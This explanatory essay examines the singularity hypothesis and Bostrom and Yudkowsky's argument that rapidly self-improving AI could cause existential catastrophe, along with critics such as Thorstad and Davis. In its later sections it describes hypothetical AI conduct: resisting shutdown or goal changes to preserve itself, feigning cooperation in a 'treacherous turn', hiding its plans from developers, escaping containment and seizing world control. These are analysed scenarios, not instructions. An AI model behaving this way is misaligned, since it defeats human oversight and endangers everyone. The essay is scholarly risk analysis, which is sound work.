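# The singularity hypothesis and the argument that AI could bring rapid existential catastrophe

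## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. If AI systems become better than people at building AI systems, they can build better ones, which can build better ones in turn. Advocates of the hypothesis expect this process, called recursive self-improvement, to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster and makes years of progress in months or less. The result would be superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in virtually all intellectual work.

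The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the singularity hypothesis a premise in the best-known argument that AI could end humanity or permanently curtail its future. The argument's strength depends a lot on exactly what that premise is, and people have used "singularity" to mean several different things.

### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good had the idea by 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problems people gave them. The important thing, he thought, was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

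The version that later writers quote came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good did not mean the argument mainly as a warning.

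*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) added a timetable. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, began with the price of computing, which several thousand scientists and engineers were then halving about every four years. If equally able machines joined them in equal numbers, the price would halve in two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial researchers, who would bring the price down faster still. In 1996, Yudkowsky gave a compact version in which computing speed doubles two years after AI reaches human level, then again after one year, six months, three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time.

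The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983 and spread it with his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge argued that progress would become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. The best comparison he could find was with evolution, in a passage reprinted on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website as *What is the Singularity?* Humans can test an idea in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test it in the world, and Vinge expected machines to bring another change as large. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, brought the idea to a mass readership.

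Academic philosophers mostly ignored these ideas until David Chalmers, already a leading philosopher of mind, published *The Singularity* (2010). He set out Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one to reject. The paper drew 26 published responses, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

Chalmers also distinguished three senses of "singularity". In a loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers adopted a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, which need not involve infinite speed or intelligence. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he described it as one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point,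 which is closer to the loose sense than to Good's intelligence explosion.

### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, has given one of its clearest statements. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he borrows a three-part definition from a 2012 volume of essays edited by the computer scientist Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

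Much of the confusion comes from writers measuring different quantities. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) lists several, including computations per second per dollar (Kurzweil's choice), economic growth, and the total output of goods and services. In the economist Robin Hanson's version, as reported in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of that kind might reduce the doubling time to a month or a week. Eden also separates hypotheses about AI from hypotheses about enhanced humans, which tend to be much more optimistic.

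The argument about catastrophe depends on the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. This is hard to measure because intelligence has no agreed unit, and some philosophers doubt that general intelligence is a single property at all. Chalmers avoids part of this problem by judging intelligence wholly by behaviour, on the grounds that a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious or "really" understands anything. Thorstad grants the concept for the sake of argument and asks for clarification only of claims about very large increases, such as the claim that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three million times in fifty years.

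Advocates expect AI to go far beyond human intelligence. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The third part, the discontinuity, requires the growth to continue until human affairs can no longer go on as before. Thorstad says advocates usually have two outcomes in mind. In the good one, machines become able to copy living people into digital form, and in the bad one, they can make humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will. Eden traces the image of a singularity to black holes. On this picture, people before the singularity can't foresee what comes after it, just as an outside observer can't see past a black hole's boundary.

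### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can mean several things, and the differences between them are enormous.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Exponential growth is accelerating if measured by the amount added, which keeps rising, but not if measured by the percentage added, which stays the same.

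Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, about the pace people associate with computer chips, the same increase would take roughly ten doublings, or 20 years. That is a short time for such a change, but it is not an explosion that would catch everyone by surprise.

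For this reason most advocates have had in mind hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. If x is the quantity and a is a positive constant, linear growth follows dx/dt = a, exponential growth follows dx/dt = ax, and the simplest hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = ax². Under the last rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, and x reaches infinity in a finite time. In one model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

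Solomonoff's argument shows where such a curve can come from. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff assumed two things:

dc/dt = Rx (money and cheap computing add researchers)

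d(ln x)/dt = Ac (researchers make computing cheaper, at a rate set by the constant A)

Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, and for any positive R, c becomes infinite in finite time. If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the time by less than a factor of five. The explosive result comes from the loop between researchers and prices, and hardly at all from the size of the budget. The main question about such a model is therefore whether the loop would hold in reality.

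Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, warning that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations no longer hold. The weak point here was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Beyond the technologies already in sight, that assumption rested on "a faith based on performance of the past". Solomonoff's more modest estimate was a scientific community at least a hundred times as large after about 11 years. Hutter likewise expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but adds that computers are so far from the physical limits that this may not matter much. Growth that stopped at a thousand times the human level would still be an explosion, so the important question is how far intelligence rises before its growth slows.

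### An infinite population by November 2026

One famous hyperbolic curve has just reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with a formula, in which t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population N goes to infinity. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was a joke; Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

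The reasoning behind the formula was more serious. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment and so may grow faster. This feedback loop is broadly similar to Solomonoff's. The formula also fitted the population record well, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years.

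Under this formula, the population doubles in about half the time left before doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025. Gibbs quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who finds the formula relatively accurate until around 1993. After that it failed badly. For the start of 2016 it gives about 17 billion people, more than twice the real number. On the predicted doomsday the world had a little over 8 billion people, and the United Nations now expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026).

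The growth stopped because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. Shendruk puts today's global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level, about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had said was needed.

This does not show that machine intelligence will level off. The case even shows that feedback of this kind can be real and last for a very long time. But a good fit to the past, even over two thousand years, could not reveal that the formula had left out something that would later matter more than everything in it. Thorstad concludes that advocates of rapid AI growth have to show both that growth is fast now and that it will stay fast while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. The second claim is much harder to support.

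### Arrival, speed and height

People who argue about the singularity are often arguing about different questions: when AI will reach roughly human level, how fast it will improve after that, and how capable it will become. Chalmers separates these questions in his premises. Human-level AI arrives "before long", which he takes to mean within centuries, and more capable systems follow "soon after", which means within decades. He uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than any human and AI++ for superintelligence.

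Most of the famous forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by about 2030. Chalmers was more cautious, saying in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

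The missed dates are a reason to doubt those forecasters' sense of timing, but they are very weak evidence about what happens once such a system exists. Likewise, if human-level AI comes sooner than Chalmers expected, it does not follow that superintelligence will come a few months later. One could consistently expect early arrival and slow progress afterwards, a long wait followed by an explosion, or an explosion that stops not far above the human level.

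The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is usually called takeoff. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or longer, and he argues that a fast or moderate one is highly likely. These labels can mislead, since a takeoff of eighteen months counts as moderate but would be one of the most abrupt events in history. If superintelligence means a thousandfold gain, doubling every two years would achieve it in about twenty years, which counts as slow.

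The singularity hypothesis does not by itself imply that anything bad will happen. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. This definition comes from Bostrom's work on existential risk, and in *The Future of Humanity* he stresses that such an event would be irreversible. A war that killed billions would therefore not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Permanently losing all power to machines would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived, if it left people with only a fraction of the future they could have had.

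Writers hold four main positions on how rapid growth in AI relates to the risk of existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that takeoff could be so quick that a system with the wrong goals would gain control of the world before anyone could correct it. Thorstad and other sceptics doubt that intelligence will grow nearly as fast as this requires. Some writers think AI could cause such a catastrophe even if progress is gradual. Others expect society to absorb AI over decades, with time to notice and fix problems.

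## How Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue from rapid self-improvement to catastrophe

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument joins a claim about how fast AI will improve to two claims about the goals that AI systems could have. Its parts come mainly from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Put in order, they run as follows:

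1. Once AI systems can improve themselves, recursive self-improvement will rapidly take one of them to superintelligence.
2. The first project to get that far will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world.
3. The project's AI system can then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.
4. The system's goals need not be humane, because almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
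5. Whatever its final goal, the system will probably have reason to acquire resources and resist interference, because agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means (the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. So, unless people take corrective measures, existential catastrophe is a serious prospect.

The first half of the argument concerns what a superintelligence would be able to do, and the second half concerns its goals. The argument needs both halves because an all-powerful system with humane goals might be very good for humanity, and a system with terrible goals but no power would do little harm.

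Bostrom and Yudkowsky also qualify their conclusions more than is often assumed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz's map of Bostrom's reasoning, presents an intelligence explosion only as a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a very rapid takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the system's goals. He thought people could in principle build a superintelligence with goals they chose, though he expected it to be difficult.

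### From self-improvement to a single winner

The first premise rests on recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "crossover" point, after which an AI system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. His case for a fast or moderate takeoff starts from this crossover and uses a simple growth equation, though he does not rule out a slow takeoff. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, summarized the chapter in *Superintelligence 6*. She called Bostrom's case one of the book's most controversial arguments and did not think it held.

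Yudkowsky gave a more concrete scenario. The first system to get good returns from improving itself starts by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on more servers. Neither step requires a new chip factory, so the system can quickly reinvest the gains. By the time these gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery, which then builds much faster processors.

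He offered this as an illustration and warned that any such story brings in many extra assumptions. One of them has since proved wrong. Yudkowsky had assumed that AI would be able to predict protein structures only when it was well on its way to superintelligence, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a narrow system that could not plan, largely solved the problem. That doesn't refute the general idea, but it is a reason to be wary of stories in which all the important abilities arrive together.

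Bostrom argues for the second premise, the decisive strategic advantage, by comparing how long a takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If the runner-up is six months behind and takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have superintelligence for almost half a year before its rival begins its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, a six-month lead is only a twentieth of that time, and the two projects will be in takeoff together for most of it. Bostrom expects the gaps between projects to resemble those between countries that developed nuclear weapons or rockets, which ran from years to decades. A takeoff of days or months would easily finish within gaps of that length.

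But the advantage would have to be enormous. The discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that a project could succeed with much less by stealing resources or controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that theft would work only if the AI were better at it than everyone else, and that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. The estimate suggests how large a lead the first premise must establish to support the second, though whether even a very large lead would give its holder control is a separate question.

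A singleton could be a world government as well as a machine, and it need not be tyrannical. A superintelligent singleton would have no serious rivals and, as Bostrom puts it, could determine global policy unilaterally. If its goals were wrong, nobody outside it could stop it or repair the damage afterwards, so the catastrophe would be permanent.

### Cognitive superpowers

Why would intelligence give a computer program so much power? Bostrom's answer is a set of six "cognitive superpowers", which the reading group lists in *Superintelligence 8*:

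- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on all of this

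A system would not need to begin with all six superpowers. One that was very good at AI research could, for example, build itself the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers make a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work, sets off an intelligence explosion and acquires the missing superpowers. While preparing in secret, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps by killing humans at the outset so that they cannot resist.

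An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilization. A system that hacks better than any human doesn't qualify, and neither does one that hacks slightly better than all human hackers combined. It is hard to deny that a system with several superpowers could take over the world, because supposing that it has them already assumes nearly everything in dispute. The argument therefore depends on whether any system would acquire superpowers.

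In a review that the reading group quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but with no special power over them.

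Both argue from the same few branches of the evolutionary tree, and that evidence won't settle much. Human power also grew enormously over the last 20,000 years, while human brains changed very little. Most of that growth came from language, writing and accumulated knowledge. This could support Davis, since raw intelligence did so little by itself for so long. But an AI system would have that accumulated knowledge from the start, so it would not need thousands of years to build it up.

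### Why an intelligent system need not have humane goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any end. An intelligent agent might want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. According to the thesis, nobody can rely on a being much more intelligent than humans to be wiser and kinder too, though many people expect it to be.

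Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold complicated goals. A system that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself would probably not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky supports the thesis by describing how to build such an agent. Start with a system that answers a purely factual question: if I took this action, how many paperclips would exist? Then connect its answers to machinery that carries out whichever action scores highest. In symbols, the system chooses the action a that maximises

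E[number of paperclips | a]

where E stands for the expected value. The result is an agent that seeks paperclips, and it gets more capable as it gets better at the factual question. Nothing in the formula is special to paperclips, so one could put almost any other quantity in their place. Nor would the agent reconsider its goal as it grew more intelligent. It would judge a change of goal as it judges everything else, by the number of paperclips to be expected, and a version of itself that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them.

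The main objection comes from moral philosophy. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence should be better than humans at discovering them, and perhaps nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved to act on it. Thorstad mentions a version of this objection in a footnote, where he says that growth in general intelligence might bring growth in moral reasoning. If the system also had suitable moral motivation, this would cast doubt on both the orthogonality and the instrumental convergence theses.

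Bostrom's first reply draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom also defends the thesis without relying on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them. A system might also become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or its mind might contain nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

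Bostrom illustrates his point with an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man might still be excellent at making plans. If "rationality" includes responding to moral truth, a superintelligence could lack it and be no less dangerous.

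I think it fair to call this a successful defence of a modest claim — successful because the claim is modest.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence with inhumane goals is possible, but not how likely one is. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a system any particular goal. To show that superintelligence is dangerous, the argument also needs a reason to think that humane goals are hard to build in.

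Bostrom argues that a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi is probably easier to make than one that values human welfare. Yudkowsky develops this point into the complexity of value thesis, which holds that happiness, freedom, beauty, justice and the other things people care about do not reduce to one another or to any short formula. An instruction such as "just make humans happy" would therefore leave most of them out.

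This argument was more persuasive when people expected programmers to write an AI system's goals by hand. Companies now train their systems on vast amounts of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people value, so a system can learn a complicated value without anyone defining it. But a system can also learn what people value without adopting those values as its goals, so the problem has shifted from describing human values to making a system act on them.

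### Why different goals lead to the same means

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for almost any end, so an intelligent agent is likely to seek them whatever its final goal. Bostrom discusses five such means. Because of them, even a system that only wanted digits of pi might be harmful.

An agent will want to preserve itself, because it can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. It will also want to keep its present goal, since a future self with different aims would stop working toward the current one. It will often want to become more intelligent and to have better technology. And it will want resources, because matter, energy and computing power can serve nearly any purpose.

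The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom dislikes the term because it suggests an inner urge. He remarks that few people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, yet doing so is a sensible step towards most of what they want. Similarly, an AI system might place no value on its own existence and still avoid being switched off, because it could not finish its task afterwards. This answers the common objection that machines would not care about survival because they did not evolve.

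Bostrom describes exceptions to each of the five. An agent might change its own goals so that others believe its promises. An agent with access to reliable experts might not bother to become more intelligent. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Resource acquisition matters most for the catastrophe argument. The natural objection is that a superintelligence with no competitors might need only the computers that run it, and so might have no reason to take over the planet, let alone the galaxy.

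Bostrom replies that advanced technology would make more resources easier to obtain and more useful to have. With one launch, a self-copying space probe could start settling a large part of the universe. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it, or computers to plan its use. A system with a tiny goal, such as making 32 paperclips, would also have a use for more resources. After making the paperclips, it could not be perfectly certain that there were 32 or that each met the specification, so it could check repeatedly with better instruments. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the system would keep checking, and gathering resources for more checks, as long as no other action scored higher.

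This reply works only if the system always chooses the action with the highest expected score, however small the gain, and has to give up nothing it cares about to get the extra resources. Bostrom states the second condition himself. The first would not hold for a system that stopped when it was 99.9% sure of its 32 paperclips, and such a system would leave the rest of the universe alone. We have to study real AI systems to find out how closely they resemble the maximiser this reply assumes, because the thesis cannot settle that in advance.

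An agent that does fit the description has two reasons to harm humans, even if it feels no hostility towards them. They might try to switch it off or change its goals, and their bodies and surroundings are made of matter it could use. Yudkowsky makes the second point in a well-known line, saying that people are made of atoms the AI "can use for something else".

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom uses the idea of a "treacherous turn" to explain why people might not notice and fix such a system before it became powerful. In this scenario, an AI system behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter. When it is strong enough to succeed, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals.

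In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines how people might be misled about AI safety. Early driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at innocent people. Engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then develops a much more general system, keeps it in an isolated test environment and finds that it behaves better and better. Anyone still worried has to argue against a long record of false alarms, a clear trend in the data, several large industries and excellent test results. The researchers then release the system, and its greater intelligence makes it more dangerous.

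Instead of lying low and waiting, a deceptive system might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to give the next version a similar goal. It might even break down in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust their next design more. A system might also start deceiving people only later. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful, charming and profitable. Then the system becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it has a reason to hide the idea.

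The treacherous turn matters because it weakens testing, the most obvious corrective measure. If a safe system and a system biding its time would each pass a test 99% of the time, a pass does not change the odds of which one is being tested. This limits what good behaviour can show, but it is not evidence that any system is biding its time, and it gives a reader who had little suspicion no reason to become more suspicious.

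One difficulty with this story is that a system would probably have reason to deceive its developers before it was good at it, and attentive developers might catch it during that period. How long the period lasts depends a great deal on how fast the system is improving.

Bostrom concludes that people should not rely on containing a superintelligence, since it would probably find ways of influencing the world that its makers had not thought of. In Betz's reconstruction, this means that only designing the system's goals has a chance of preventing the takeover, so most of the corrective measures in the argument's conclusion would have to be taken beforehand.

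### What is left without speed

The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses would apply equally if AI took thirty years to reach superintelligence instead of three months, because neither depends on how fast AI improves. A paperclip maximiser that took decades to build would have the same goals as one that took months.

Much of the argument's reliance on speed comes from its claim that a superintelligence could bring every resource on Earth under its control. That claim depends on superpowers, and a superpower is an advantage over everybody else at the time. In Betz's map, the claim is one of three premises in the takeover step, alongside orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Speed appears on the map only among the reasons to expect superintelligence this century, so a reader might conclude that the rest of the argument survives without it.

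Rapid self-improvement widens the gap between AI and humans, because the world has no time to adapt to a system that improves within weeks. If the improvement took thirty years, people could use each new generation of AI to strengthen their defences and research. Thorstad points out that anyone who drops the claim that AI would have superpowers must show that more ordinary means, such as hacking, money and social influence, would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

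In this argument, rapid self-improvement also produces a single winner. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that one project could win even in a gradual takeoff, but he later decided that his original argument contained a big mistake.

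Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion would leave no time to correct mistakes, and that plans which rely on humans to react to AI systems, restrain them or punish them would probably fail in the long run. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander writes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they need to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on steering governments and companies.

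Finally, the prospect of rapid self-improvement makes action urgent. Thorstad argues that if the danger is distant, safety work on today's systems may be useless for the systems that eventually matter, and later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem. If an intelligence explosion could happen within a few years, the problem can't be left to them.

The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes progress that jumps from progress that is fast but continuous. An eighteen-month takeoff could follow a smooth curve, with no single breakthrough, and still be too fast for most parliaments to pass a law about it. Evidence that AI improves smoothly is therefore evidence against a sudden leap by one secret project, but much weaker evidence that people would have time to respond.

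Slower progress also changes how an AI system would pursue its goals. Bostrom notes that the case for unlimited expansion is clearest for a singleton, and that agents competing with others of similar power may find expansion not worth the resources. A system surrounded by capable rivals might do better by trading and keeping agreements. Its final goal would be no more humane, but the system would have less opportunity to pursue that goal.

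### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky has since stopped relying on an intelligence explosion in his argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. They describe recursive self-improvement and expect it to happen, but give it little space.

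In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they call recursive self-improvement at unprecedented speed "decently likely" but say their argument does not depend on it. The argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. In their view, how quickly this happens does not matter much to the outcome.

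This is a large change from 2013, when Yudkowsky based the importance of getting AI goals right on four theses, the first of which was the intelligence explosion. The argument now depends mostly on how companies make AI systems. Engineers grow a modern system through training instead of writing its goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process produces drives that its makers did not choose and do not understand. They go well beyond the orthogonality thesis that a superintelligence could have inhumane goals, claiming that present methods would almost certainly give it some.

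The supplement still allows for sudden change through threshold effects. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average and runs away if it produces slightly more, although the underlying physics is the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened with human intelligence. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. They grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. AI systems can grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4, released four years later, has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate.

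The comparison makes a threshold believable but doesn't show where it lies, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. The crucial change in humans might have been language, abstract thought, a mixture of many abilities or something nobody has considered. They also accept that AI might not encounter the same threshold, since AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning. As Davis's elephant example shows, brain size can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have much larger brains than humans but have not developed spaceflight.

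Yudkowsky and Soares are right that speed makes no difference to the outcome only if extra time would not help. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study many generations of increasingly capable systems, see how their training goes wrong and try again. Governments could react to early accidents, and rival AI systems might hold one another back. To conclude that everyone dies even then, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that the alignment problem would remain unsolved after decades of work, that nobody would stop in the meantime, and that several superintelligences would be no safer for humans than one. Without the intelligence explosion, they don't have to defend a forecast about growth, but they need a much stronger claim about the difficulty of alignment and the incompetence of institutions.

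They still appeal to speed to argue for urgency. They warn that waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task could leave very little time, and compare it to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the moon. It took hominids millions of years to get halfway and two days to do the rest. The case for urgency does not require showing that a fast takeoff is likely. A government that prepares for a fast takeoff acts too early if the takeoff is slow, which is expensive, but a government that prepares for a slow one may have no chance to act if the takeoff is fast.

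## The original reasons to expect an intelligence explosion

Good called it unquestionable that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. But each new machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, until progress stops not far above the human level. Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky each tried to explain why this would not happen.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

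Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to superintelligence has three steps. People will build human-level AI, they will extend it to AI+ (more intelligent than any human), and AI+ will lead to AI++ (superintelligence).

He has two main arguments that human-level AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, ought to do it much faster.

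Whether AI+ follows depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously an extendible method, and neither is copying a brain into a computer, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But almost every program has had room for improvement, and Chalmers expected the same of a learning algorithm. Developers built today's leading systems by machine learning and have kept improving the method, so this step of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

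The hard step is from AI+ to superintelligence. Suppose people build a system, AI₁, that is δ times as intelligent as they are, where δ is greater than 1. Suppose also that any system at least δ times as intelligent as its maker can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. Then AI₁ can build AI₂, AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on without end. If superintelligence means some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred, the series eventually reaches it.

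This series relies on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If each gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no system in the series will ever be even 22% more intelligent than those people.

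Chalmers thought this thesis was the best one for opponents to attack, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the published responses concentrated on it. For his argument, it would be enough if the thesis held for a hundred generations of one type of system. His evidence was that fairly small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing.

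The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. A steady 10% gain on one scale is a fixed addition on a logarithmic version of that scale, and so a shrinking percentage of the total. The argument therefore needs a measure on which a hundredfold gain really is enormous. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing intelligence with a more specific ability, such as programming. If good programmers can write programs that program better than they do, programming ability will explode, even if there is no such thing as general intelligence.

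Other abilities will then explode only if they rise along with programming. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The argument about catastrophe depends on Bostrom's superpowers, and there is no guarantee that they would all improve together. An explosion in programming might greatly improve hacking but do much less for social manipulation. Chalmers replies that a very good designer could build other systems with the abilities it lacked. This seems right for many abilities, though somebody would have to show it for each.

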